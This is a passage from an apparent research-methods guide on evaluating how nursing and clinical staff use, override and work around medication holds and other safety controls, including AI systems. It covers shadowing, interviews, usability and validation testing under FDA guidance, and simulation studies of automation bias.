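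People who have stopped using a system are the hardest to find and may have had the most trouble with it. In the nursing home, they could be a nurse who has gone back to a paper list, a manager who no longer uses the pause, or someone who has resigned. Researchers can look for inactive user accounts and write to staff who left recently.

A reasonable sample for the home would be four day nurses, four night nurses, two agency nurses, two nurses in their first three months, two people who have left or avoid the system, the pharmacist, the manager and the receptionist. These 17 people can reveal what kinds of problems occur, but not how common each one is. If both agency nurses misunderstand the override policy, the home should check what other agency nurses have been told, and should not report that 100% of agency nurses are confused.

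The manager should not choose the participants or know who refused. A researcher can hand out the invitations and hold interviews at different times so that night staff do not have to come in on a day off.

### Shadowing and interviewing

Shadowing means following one person through their work, as researchers did in the Kenyan clinics that use AI Consult. Debono and colleagues shadowed nurses in 61 observation sessions and watched the ward more generally in another 30. Sessions lasted from two and a half hours to more than nine. The team took notes under standard headings, including place, people, objects, the order of events, what people were trying to achieve and what they seemed to feel.

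For a medication hold, the observer should write down the clock time, the words on the screen and what the nurse did, and keep any interpretation in a separate column. If the nurse "sighed and pressed Continue after two seconds", the observer should record that, and put "ignored the warning" in the interpretation column because it is a guess. The team also has to agree beforehand when an observer must speak up, because no observer should let a resident receive the wrong drug to avoid affecting the data.

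A contextual interview takes place during the work or right after it, with the equipment in view. In *Environmental contamination and cleaning practices in long-term care*, observers followed cleaners and asked, for example, what might prevent them from entering a resident's room to clean. People often find such questions easier to answer than general ones about "the system" because they can point to what they mean.

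A critical-incident interview reconstructs one past event in order. The psychologist John Flanagan described the technique in 1954, and it suits rare events such as an emergency pause, which an observer could wait a year to see. The interviewer asks first about the most recent event, because people asked for a memorable one tend to describe a disaster or a triumph. The method's main weakness is that it relies on memory. System logs can help establish the times, but the interviewer should show them only after the person has given an unprompted account.

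The wording can push people towards praise or complaint in any of these methods.

| When | Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a hold | "Was that annoying?" | "What was happening there?" |
| Looking at the screen together | "Does this warning help you catch mistakes?" | "What on this screen did you use, if anything?" |
| Reconstructing an event | "Why didn't you override it sooner?" | "What did you know at that point, and what did you do next?" |
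| Asking about workarounds | "Do you ever break the rules?" | "What do people here do when a hold stops a dose they think is right?" |
| Closing | "Would a shorter form be better?" | "If this happened again tomorrow, what would you keep and what would you change?" |

Debono and colleagues asked nurses about their colleagues' workarounds as well as their own, so nurses could describe common practice without admitting to it themselves. They also asked when the electronic system made the work easier, so the interviews covered its benefits as well as its problems.

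### The 2008 study of barcode workarounds

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) is the classic study of how staff get around an interlock. With these systems, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug package before giving a drug, and the software warns the nurse if they do not match the prescription. The researchers studied the systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed nurses 31 times, interviewed 29 nurses and other staff, sat in on meetings, and helped one hospital list the ways its medication process could fail. They also analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

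A study of barcode systems for giving medication found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses skipped a scan or recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. Others stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes and supply cupboards or wore them on their belts, so they could pass the software's identity check while the patient was in another room.

Nurses had reasons for these workarounds, which a manager looking only at compliance would miss. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and carts were too big for the rooms. Some labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Problems with technology and organisation each contributed to all 15 types of workaround. One workaround, giving a drug without scanning it, was linked to 19 of the 31 causes, so fixing the batteries alone would not have ended it.

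Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they recorded (31,772 of 307,698). This is a share of all administrations, and the overrides include cases where the nurse could not scan at all, so it is not comparable with the share of warnings that users override. In about 24,600 of these overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan. Koppel and colleagues had to observe staff to find the causes of such entries. Separate figures for a later year show the benefit of the scanners. Staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans of a drug or patient.

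The study does not show which workarounds harmed patients, and its observers did not watch any night shifts. Barcode systems also apply fixed rules, whereas an AI can hold a dose for reasons that a nurse cannot check by looking at the package. The physical and organisational causes of workarounds apply more readily to AI, because an AI on a medication cart depends on the same batteries, wireless signal and staffing.

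### Tracing a workaround to its cause

Field notes and interview transcripts soon run to hundreds of pages, so researchers code them, attaching short labels to passages so they can compare similar events. One simple scheme uses the parts of the work system as the main labels. In *A qualitative study of barriers and facilitators to pediatric early warning score*, two researchers sorted statements under the SEIPS headings, added narrower labels as themes emerged, and compared their coding. Disagreements are useful because they often show that a label is vague.

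For the Saturday hold, a coder might label the phone call to the manager "decide", "organisation" and "unclear authority". The late chart entry is harder to label. It departs from the prescribed procedure, but it is a workaround only if the nurse was getting past an obstacle. If she forgot, it was a lapse. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier studies, faced the same problem with unchecked identity bands, and classed the omission as a workaround when the barrier was the time the check took.

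The researcher therefore asks the day nurse what she was trying to do and what stood in the way. Suppose she answers that the cart does not fit through the bedroom doors, so she leaves it in the corridor and enters all the afternoon's doses when she returns to it. The painkiller appeared to be three hours early because of this late recording. A handheld device might prevent the next such hold, but a better explanation on the hold screen or more training on overrides would not.

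One nurse's account is only a hypothesis. If it is right, late entries should be rarer in rooms with wide doors and on days when the nurse carries a tablet computer. The researcher should check the chart for this pattern and for cases that do not fit it. If entries are also late in rooms with wide doors, that would suggest another cause, such as too few staff in the afternoon.

Comparing sites can expose causes that people at either site take for granted. Both Australian hospitals had an alert for overdue medication. At one, it appeared beside patients' names on the ward list, and each patient had a named nurse. Nurses there described the alert as a sign of personal failure. At the other, a team shared the work, and staff saw the alert only after opening a patient's record. They generally treated it as a reminder. Some nurses in the study marked late drugs as "delayed" to make the alert disappear.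 The hospitals differed in too many ways to show whether the display or the staffing caused the distress, but retraining individual nurses would have addressed neither.

### Alarms and pauses in Swedish care homes

Two recent studies describe staff working with systems that monitor residents and send alarms to care workers' phones. Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues (2026), in *To Have One Extra Eye*, interviewed 28 people at a nursing home with 32 apartments: 21 care workers, four nurses and therapists, and three managers. Sensors there detected movements such as getting out of bed, and trained care workers adjusted the settings for each resident. Staff said the system made their work calmer. They could look at an anonymised image before deciding whether to go in, and they thought residents slept better.

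At the same home, staff could leave an alarm paused without noticing. Care workers checked in when they entered an apartment so that their own movements would not set off the alarm. If they forgot to check out, the alarm stayed off. One worker suggested that the check-in should end automatically after a while. That would help, although a limit shorter than the time needed to bathe a resident would cause false alarms. Staff were also sometimes unsure who was responsible for changing the alarm settings. On a map of the work, noticing that a pause is still on and changing the settings would both appear as steps with nobody assigned to them.

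Iversen and colleagues heard about calm too, but also about constant interruption. They observed three care homes for two to eight days each, interviewed 49 care workers and managers at seven facilities, and filmed five situations. Some workers valued being able to check on a resident without disturbing her. Another said the phone beeped all the time, which was very stressful because she had to look at it even when she knew her residents were safe beside her.

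One of the films shows this burden. A resident is telling a care worker about a garden when an alarm sounds. The resident breaks off, then continues, but the worker takes out her phone and looks down. The resident turns to the researcher behind the camera and tells her the story instead. A questionnaire about workload would probably miss this because the delay is short and much of the burden falls on the resident.

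The difference between the two studies may lie in the alarm settings or in the methods. Rönning and colleagues relied on interviews, mostly group interviews that the manager had scheduled. Only four of the care workers had worked nights, when all 32 apartments formed a single alarm group. The researchers had expected complaints about the system monitoring staff, but participants said their early worries had passed. That may well be true, but they might also have been reluctant to complain in front of colleagues who could look up who had switched off each alarm.

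### What clinicians want from limits in brain stimulators

Interviews can also collect views on interlocks that hardly exist yet. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland. Closed-loop devices read brain signals and automatically adjust electrical stimulation, for instance to treat Parkinson's disease. Seven clinicians stressed clearly defined safety boundaries, for example to prevent harmful effects while a patient is driving. Several wanted limits that the AI could not exceed. Nine saw little value in knowing technical details such as the type of algorithm.

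The other 13 of the 20 participants did not necessarily oppose boundaries, because these were open conversations mainly about how AI should explain its output. The answers are largely predictions, since AI is still rare in these devices. A clinician who asks for a hard limit may not have considered what a patient should do if his tremor is getting worse and the limit stops an increase in stimulation. The sample leans towards men, who made up 18 of the 20, and towards senior researchers, since everyone had to have published in the field and only one was a resident physician. Observing nurses and patients who live with the devices could reveal problems that this group would not anticipate.

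### How observation and interviews mislead

Staff hide workarounds when they expect punishment. Nurses lowered their voices when they told Debono's researcher about workarounds, and called them "naughty" or "dodgy". One nurse said in an interview that she never used workarounds, although the researcher had seen her use them. Others believed that managers tolerated broken rules until something went wrong, and would then blame the nurse. Staff would probably disclose even less if the home's own manager ran the study.

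Debono and colleagues could recognise the denial because they had watched the work as well as asked about it. The nursing home can also use an outside researcher and tell staff in advance what she would have to report, such as immediate danger to a resident. Removing names is not enough in a small home, because a phrase like "an agency nurse on Saturday evening" identifies one person. Reports can describe the obstacle, such as carts that do not fit through doors, and leave out the shift.

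Being watched changes what people do. Koppel's team expected nurses to follow the rules more closely in front of an observer, so their list of workarounds is more likely to be too short than too long. Long visits help because people get used to the observer. The ambulance researchers tried to stay out of the way and ask follow-up questions neutrally. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals, a method in which staff do not know exactly what the observer is looking for. Staff may behave more naturally under this method, but in a home with a dozen nurses, they could become unwilling to be interviewed if they discovered the observer's real purpose.

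The home can check whether the observer changes what nurses do by comparing override rates on observed and ordinary shifts. If nurses override 60% of holds on ordinary shifts and 40% when the observer is present, her presence has probably made them more careful. With only 40 observed holds, though, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance.

Experienced staff may describe their work honestly and still leave out the burden, because they no longer notice it. One Australian nurse praised the electronic record as easy to use, partly because staff had found their own shortcuts. Koppel's team suspected that their count missed some workarounds that had become accepted as best practice before they arrived. Iversen and colleagues use the term "alarm competence" for the knowledge that lets a care worker dismiss a false alarm. They watched one worker switch off an alarm from a room without checking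 it, because she knew that nobody lived there. To an observer, this looks just like alert fatigue, and the only way to tell them apart is to find out whether the dismissed alarms were false.

One way to recover the forgotten steps is to ask an experienced nurse to teach a new starter how to deal with a hold. The observer writes down everything the nurse explains that isn't in the manual, and each time the new starter asks why.

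## Testing whether people can find, use and release the controls

Usability testing shows whether someone with no experienced colleague to ask, such as an agency nurse alone on her first night, could work the controls. The simplest methods need a drawing of the screen and an afternoon. The most demanding needs the finished product and about 15 people from each group of users.

### Six tasks for every test

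The manager's pause is the nursing home's most important control to test, because she may have to use it at night after a year without touching it. Suppose pausing the AI lets nurses give doses without its checks. Researchers could then use these six tasks in a test, defining success before the first session.

| Task | What the tester does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| **Find the control** | Says that the AI is wrongly holding every dose for one resident, without mentioning a pause | The manager reaches the pause without a hint |
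| **Read the state** | Shows the screen and asks what the AI is doing | She says whether it is running or paused, and points to what told her |
| **Stop it** | Asks her to deal with the problem | She pauses the AI for that resident and nobody else |
| **Say what happens to the resident** | Asks, "What happens with his 8 o'clock tablets now?" | She says that the nurse can give them, but that the AI will not check them |
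| **Resume** | Says that the supplier has fixed the fault | She restarts the AI and confirms that it is checking doses again |
| **Undo a mistaken stop** | Starts with the wrong resident's checks paused | She restores them and finds the doses that went unchecked |

The fourth task needs a question because watching a manager press buttons doesn't show whether she understands what a pause does. If she thinks the AI still checks doses during a pause, she won't ask the nurses to check them more carefully.

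### Inspecting the design

Specialists can find many faults in the controls before users test them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), its main guidance on the subject, describes two kinds of inspection. In a heuristic analysis, specialists compare the screens with established design rules, such as keeping the system's state visible and making actions reversible. In an expert review, clinicians or human factors specialists rely more on their own experience. Several reviewers are likely to find more problems than one reviewer working alone.

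Software designers usually do a cognitive walkthrough themselves, working through one task and asking at each step whether a user would know what to aim for, notice the right control, recognise it and understand the system's response. If the pause control is in a menu called "Settings", they might doubt that a manager trying to stop a run of wrong holds would look there. The FDA uses the same term for a session in which a tester guides real users through the task and asks them to explain any difficulty.

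Inspections are cheap, but they depend on specialists guessing what other people will do. The FDA warns that use errors often surprise analysts, so it also recommends watching people use the device.

### Thinking aloud with a prototype

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they try to complete a task. The tester avoids helping, so if a manager asks, "Do I press this?", the tester can reply, "What would you do if I weren't here?"

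When Arun and colleagues tested their ophthalmology prototype this way, each session took about 45 minutes. After the tasks, the doctors compared alternative versions of the screen and circled whatever was unclear on printed screenshots. The researchers then ranked the problems by severity, frequency and the effort needed to fix them. All five doctors preferred AI suggestions worded as statements rather than questions. One wanted to be able to explain a disagreement with the AI, "maybe in one line". That request suggests trying a short, optional reason box in the nursing home before making nurses fill in a long one.

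Thinking aloud can change how people work, since a manager who has to explain each step may avoid a mistake she would otherwise have made. The FDA therefore accepts thinking aloud during development but not in the final test.

### Confusing one mode with another

A mode is a system state that changes what the controls or displays mean. Mode confusion occurs when someone acts as if the system were in a different mode. In a hypothetical example from FDA, a user means to pause an alarm briefly but turns it off permanently. The control was labelled "silence", a word that has meant different things on different equipment. The suggested remedies are to drop the word and to add a confirmation step before the alarm is turned off permanently. In another example, a device times out and returns to its old settings while the user believes it has kept the new ones.

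Care workers at the Swedish nursing home had a similar problem when they forgot to check out of an apartment and its alarm stayed off. An AI system can have more states than an alarm. It may be running, paused by a person, suspended after a hand-back, or running without some of the data it needs, and all four can look the same when the screen shows no alerts.

To test for mode confusion, the tester can change the AI's state while the participant is busy, for instance by having a colleague pause it during a phone call, and then ask whether it is running or paused. One correct answer is weak evidence, because a participant who guesses will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly on four screens in a row is about 6% (0.5⁴). If managers fail, a message such as "Paused for room 12 until 21:30. The AI is not checking his doses" would give them more information than a grey icon.

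### The final validation test

A validation test checks whether the intended users can operate the final design safely in realistic conditions. FDA recommends that the test include every critical task, which is any task that could cause serious harm if someone did it wrongly or not at all. The definition is based on the severity of the harm because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate. So a pause that managers use once a year can be as critical as a button that nurses press every day.

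Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes days, before the test, because people forget. Even a gap of a few days would make the nursing home's pause seem easier to use than it is, so it would be better to test some managers months after their training. Testers should time a task only if they have decided in advance that speed matters clinically, as it would for an emergency pause. They also record close calls, in which someone corrects a mistake before it causes harm. Interviews come after the tasks and cannot replace observation, since people may make several errors without noticing any.

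*Human factors validation study of an artificial neural network‑based preoperative decision‑support tool* (Allfelt, Bendahl and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Swedish physicians to use an AI web calculator on five simulated patients. The calculator estimates the probability that a woman's breast cancer has not spread to the lymph nodes in her armpit. The physicians gave it an excellent mean score of 89.5 on the System Usability Scale. Yet three of the 20 failed to use the reset button, which clears one patient's data before the next patient's is entered, in each of the four cases that required it.

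The button was black and sat at the bottom of the calculator. After each calculation, the page jumped to a graph at the top, hiding the button. In an earlier evaluation, six people answered questions after trying the calculator and reported no serious usability problems. Allfelt and colleagues moved the button to the top, gave it brighter colours and an icon, and tested the new version with six other people. With so few people, if 15% of users still failed to use the new button, all six would succeed 38% of the time (0.85⁶).

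The researchers had set a pass mark of 90% for each task, so two failures among the 20 would have been acceptable. FDA advises against judging a validation test by such a number, and recommends finding the cause of each serious error and deciding whether a better design could prevent it. This approach is safer for an emergency pause, because it calls for investigation even if only two managers can't find the control.

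### What 15 participants can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or if their knowledge or abilities would affect how they use the device, so professionals and lay people count separately. If nurses, managers and relatives all operated part of the nursing home's system, its manufacturer would need at least 45 participants. One home does not have 15 managers, so the manufacturer would have to recruit from many homes.

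In an experiment published in 2003, Faulkner had 60 people with varying computer experience test a piece of software. Random samples of five people found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and 90% at worst.

These percentages describe that software and those users. For other cases, the usual formula for the chance that at least one participant runs into a problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the share of users the problem affects and N is the number of participants. *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2014) also discusses this formula.

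| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 2% | 10% | 26% | 45% |

A problem that affects 10% of users has about a one in five chance of staying hidden in a test of 15 people (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). This calculation assumes that the tester recognises the problem when it occurs and that each participant is equally likely to have it. In real groups, the likelihood varies from person to person. If only agency nurses struggle with a control and the sample includes none, adding more permanent staff will not reveal the problem.

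Borsci and colleagues argue that no sample size chosen in advance can guarantee a reliable test. They recommend estimating p, the average chance that one participant reveals a given problem, as results come in, and adding participants until the test has probably found a chosen share of the problems, such as 97% for a medical device. This works well during development, when a team can stop after four people make the same mistake and fix the screen. It helps less with rare problems, because early participants may not encounter them.

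Even if all 15 managers pause the AI successfully, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. This is the one-sided 95% bound, the failure rate at which 15 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The shortcut used for the Utah pilot (here 3/15) gives 20%, which slightly overstates the bound for a sample this small. To bring the bound below 5%, the manufacturer would need to test 59 managers with no failures.

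Fifteen people are enough to find many common design faults, but far too few to show that failures are rare. Whether to test more people depends on the consequences of missing a fault. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer’s Perspective* describes a method that weighs the expected losses from undetected errors against the cost of extra participants. For a needle-free adrenaline injector, the method gave an optimal sample size of 100, based on results from the first 20 people.

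### Device rules in 2026

The international standard for this work is IEC 62366-1 (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2015). It sets out how manufacturers should analyse, design and evaluate a device's usability where it affects safety. The process covers correct use and use errors. It can identify abnormal use but doesn't assess or reduce the risks from it.

Under the definition that FDA adopted in August 2026, as the human factors consultancy Research Collective describes it, a deliberate violation counts as abnormal use only if the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the design. A manufacturer might want to apply that label to the workaround in which nurses deliberately stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, but wristbands that still scan after a patient has chewed them might be a reasonable way to control the risk.

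The August revision, the first since 2016, updated definitions, removed a report template and referred manufacturers to newer guidance on what to submit. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the expectations for critical tasks and validation tests did not change, so the advice on 15 participants still applies.

The newer guidance dates from 29 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August. Lenz (2026) points out in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that manufacturers previously could not always tell which devices needed human factors testing as part of a submission. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing, explains the use-related risk analysis at the centre of the guidance. The analysis is a table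 of every user task, with the possible errors, the harm they could cause, the measures against them and the evidence that those measures work. One row for the nursing home might cover a manager who thinks the AI restarts by itself after a pause. The possible harm is an unchecked double dose of an opioid, the measure is a message that stays on screen, and the evidence is her performance on the "resume" task.

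Submissions fall into three categories:

- **Category 1:** the change does not affect how people use the device, so a short conclusion and summary are enough.
- **Category 2:** the manufacturer explains why it need not submit new validation data, for example because the device has no critical tasks.
- **Category 3:** the manufacturer submits a full report with a validation test, for example after replacing an infusion pump's programming screen with a touchscreen.

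FDA stresses that the category determines only the paperwork and does not lower the standard of testing.

One example of category 1 is an improved algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut, with no change to the user interface. That category is reasonable if the users' work stays the same. In the nursing home, however, a new algorithm could raise the number of holds from ten to 20 a day without changing any screen. The manufacturer should treat that as a change in use, because nurses who face twice as many holds may read each one less carefully.

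No finished usability standard deals specifically with AI devices. *Medical devices*, a listing from the German standards body DIN, lists a technical specification on the subject, IEC TS 62366-3, as a project that began on 3 August 2026.

### Testing thresholds as well as buttons

A hold can be easy to understand and still appear at the wrong times. Before switching on dose limits for infusion pumps, researchers at a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki tested them with simulated programming errors (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*). They began with the unit's 601 medication error reports from 2018 and 2019, 21 of which involved a wrong infusion rate. The known causes included misplaced decimal points and mix-ups between two drugs' rates.

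The researchers turned these errors into test cases for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, and four drugs. They set each upper limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. All the limits were soft stops. Two researchers then programmed the pumps and recorded whether a warning appeared.

| What the researchers programmed | Test cases | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The usual rate | 32 | 0 |
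| Twice the usual rate | 32 | 12 (38%) |
| Five times the usual rate | 32 | 26 (81%) |
| Ten times the usual rate | 32 | 32 (100%) |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 (24%) |

The limits caught every tenfold error but missed most doubled doses, because twice a low dose can still be below the highest usual dose. For fentanyl, a strong opioid, the limit was 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour. A baby on the lowest usual dose of 0.5 could receive four times as much without a warning. The limits missed most mix-ups for the same reason. One of the original reports described a nurse pausing the wrong infusion, an error that no upper dose limit can catch.

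The absence of false alarms is unsurprising, because the researchers had set every limit above the highest usual dose, so usual doses could trigger a warning only if someone had set up the pump incorrectly. They did not test the exceptionally high doses that some babies need. No nurses took part, so the results show when warnings appear but not whether anyone would act on them.

The nursing home's supplier could use the same approach before launch. It could take a month of past doses, about 15,000, add tenfold errors, duplicates and doses meant for another resident, and run them all through the AI. A pharmacist would decide beforehand which ones the AI should hold. The Saturday painkiller belongs in the set too, because the AI followed the chart but the chart was wrong. The supplier would need to run the same cases again after every update because, unlike a pump's limit, which stays the same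 until someone changes it, a new version of an AI model can start holding doses that the old one let through.

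## Simulation experiments with deliberate AI errors

In a simulation, researchers decide in advance which of the AI's outputs are right, so they can score every response. On a real ward, a nurse who overrides the AI's hold on a dose may have spared a resident hours of pain or given him a double dose, and it can take a pharmacist's review to find out which. Running past doses through the nursing home's AI shows which ones it holds, but not how nurses respond to the holds.

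### Why right and wrong outputs need separate scores

A fair test includes both justified and mistaken holds and scores them separately. Otherwise, a nurse could get a perfect score by obeying every hold when all are justified, or by overriding every hold when all are mistaken.

A rise in average accuracy can hide serious failures. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may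 have found a source convincing because they were already changing their minds.

A hard case can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong output was not necessarily misled by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion. When the AI ran in shadow mode, logging its suggestions without showing them, physicians still made the same error as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Without the shadow-mode comparison, researchers might have attributed all 29 errors to the AI.

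Estimates of automation bias vary widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Participants in a study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues also cite a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement.

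Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's advice. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice.

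### Telling good judgement from obedience

Researchers can use signal detection theory to analyse the two scores together. It separates sensitivity (how well people tell justified stops from unjustified ones) from the criterion (how readily they obey any stop).

Suppose the nursing home tests two versions of its medication hold. In design A, a nurse can override a hold with one tap. Design B demands a written reason. A nurse heeds a hold if she withholds or changes the dose. If H is the share of justified holds that nurses heed and F is the share of unjustified holds that they heed, then:

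- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. The results in the table are invented.

| | Design A: one tap | Design B: written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Justified holds heeded (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Unjustified holds heeded (F) | 30% | 50% |
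| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −0.52 | 0 |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | **1.37** | **1.28** |
| **Criterion (c)** | **−0.16** | **−0.64** |

A sensitivity of zero would mean that nurses obey good and bad holds equally often. A negative criterion means that they lean towards obeying. Design B makes nurses more likely to obey holds but no better at telling good ones from bad. Its sensitivity is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error, which would be about ±0.56 even with 100 holds of each kind per design.

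B could still be the safer choice. If 30 of every 100 holds are justified, nurses using B stop three more wrong doses than nurses using A (27 instead of 24), but they also withhold or change 14 more correct ones (35 instead of 21). This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong dose does, on average, at least five times as much harm as an unnecessary hold. That might be true for opioids, but probably not for vitamins.

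Which design has the higher overall accuracy depends on how many holds are justified. With 30% justified, nurses respond correctly to 73% of holds in A and 62% in B. With 90% justified, they respond correctly to 79% in A and 86% in B, although they respond to each type of hold exactly as before. If researchers report only overall accuracy, their results may therefore reflect the mix of cases they chose.

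To raise sensitivity, the home would have to give nurses better information. For the Saturday painkiller, the screen could have labeled 5 pm as the time the day nurse entered the dose, so that it didn't look like the time the resident took it.

The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and fail for anyone who heeds all or none of the holds. When each nurse sees only a few holds, researchers should analyse all the nurses together in a statistical model that allows for differences between them.

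### Building the scenario

Simulating a realistic error rate takes many rounds. The home's AI holds 2% of doses, so a nurse who gives 40 doses in a round meets less than one hold on average. Researchers could instead simulate three rounds with 120 doses and eight holds, four justified and four unjustified. Holds would be more than three times as common as usual, but still rare enough for the nurse to settle into a routine. Thirty nurses would provide 120 responses to each kind of hold. The scenario should also include a wrong dose that the AI lets through, because nurses may check less carefully when they expect the AI to catch mistakes.

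The workload has to feel like an evening shift, with interruptions such as a call bell ringing, a daughter phoning about her father, and a colleague asking for the keys to the drugs cupboard. These interruptions should come equally often before justified and unjustified holds. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of an interruption for poor judgement.

Each case needs one version in which the AI is right and another in which it is wrong, with different nurses seeing each. If the AI were always wrong about the most complicated resident, researchers could not separate the effect of its error from the difficulty of the case. The first one or two outputs should be correct, to give participants a reason to trust the system, and the remaining cases should come in random order. Clinicians who are not taking part should try the cases first and say whether the errors are believable.

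What participants hear beforehand can change the results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a report of three experiments with invented tissue samples, found that people adopted less of an AI's bias after such warnings. The home's nurses should therefore get the same introduction that staff will get when the real system arrives, with no extra hint that some holds are wrong.

Withholding that hint is a mild deception, so the session must end with a debriefing. The researcher first asks whether anything about the AI seemed odd, because people who guessed the purpose may have behaved differently. She then explains which outputs were wrong and why. Without this explanation, a nurse might go back to work distrusting a reliable product or believing that a planted overdose was a normal dose.

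### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward in London. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an AI display, and a researcher played the bedside nurse, using scripted answers. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise the doses.

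The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses. The first was always safe. After each recommendation, the physician said whether they would stop the doses if the system were about to give them automatically.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting stopped unsafe recommendations as hits and stopped safe ones as false alarms gives a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of about −0.2. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion. Physicians also wanted a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations.

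Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than seniors (70% versus 28%), so a night shift with no senior to call could be less safe than these results suggest. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. She persuaded two junior physicians to accept a recommendation they had decided to stop.

The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients to care for. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. Asking physicians after every recommendation whether to stop it probably inflated the rate too, since nobody asks this on a real ward.

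### When the AI withholds its answer

Selective prediction is one way to protect people from wrong advice. The AI withholds answers that are likely to be wrong or uncertain and leaves the decision to the clinician, much like a small hand-back. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians then decide as they would without AI.

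The 259 clinicians worked through nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real hospital records. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur together. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, which the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system. Half of the six cases included a wrong or withheld prediction, and the results below cover only the conditions those predictions concerned.

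| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed cases (condition present, no treatment) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatment (condition absent) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back almost to its original level, but it did not reduce missed cases. Clinicians still left 42% of the conditions untreated, compared with 31% when they had no AI. In acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may be the more dangerous error.

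The clinicians may have read the AI's silence as a "no", even though everyone in that group first had to confirm that it did not mean that. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the missing one. Missed cases increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by two points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld answers.

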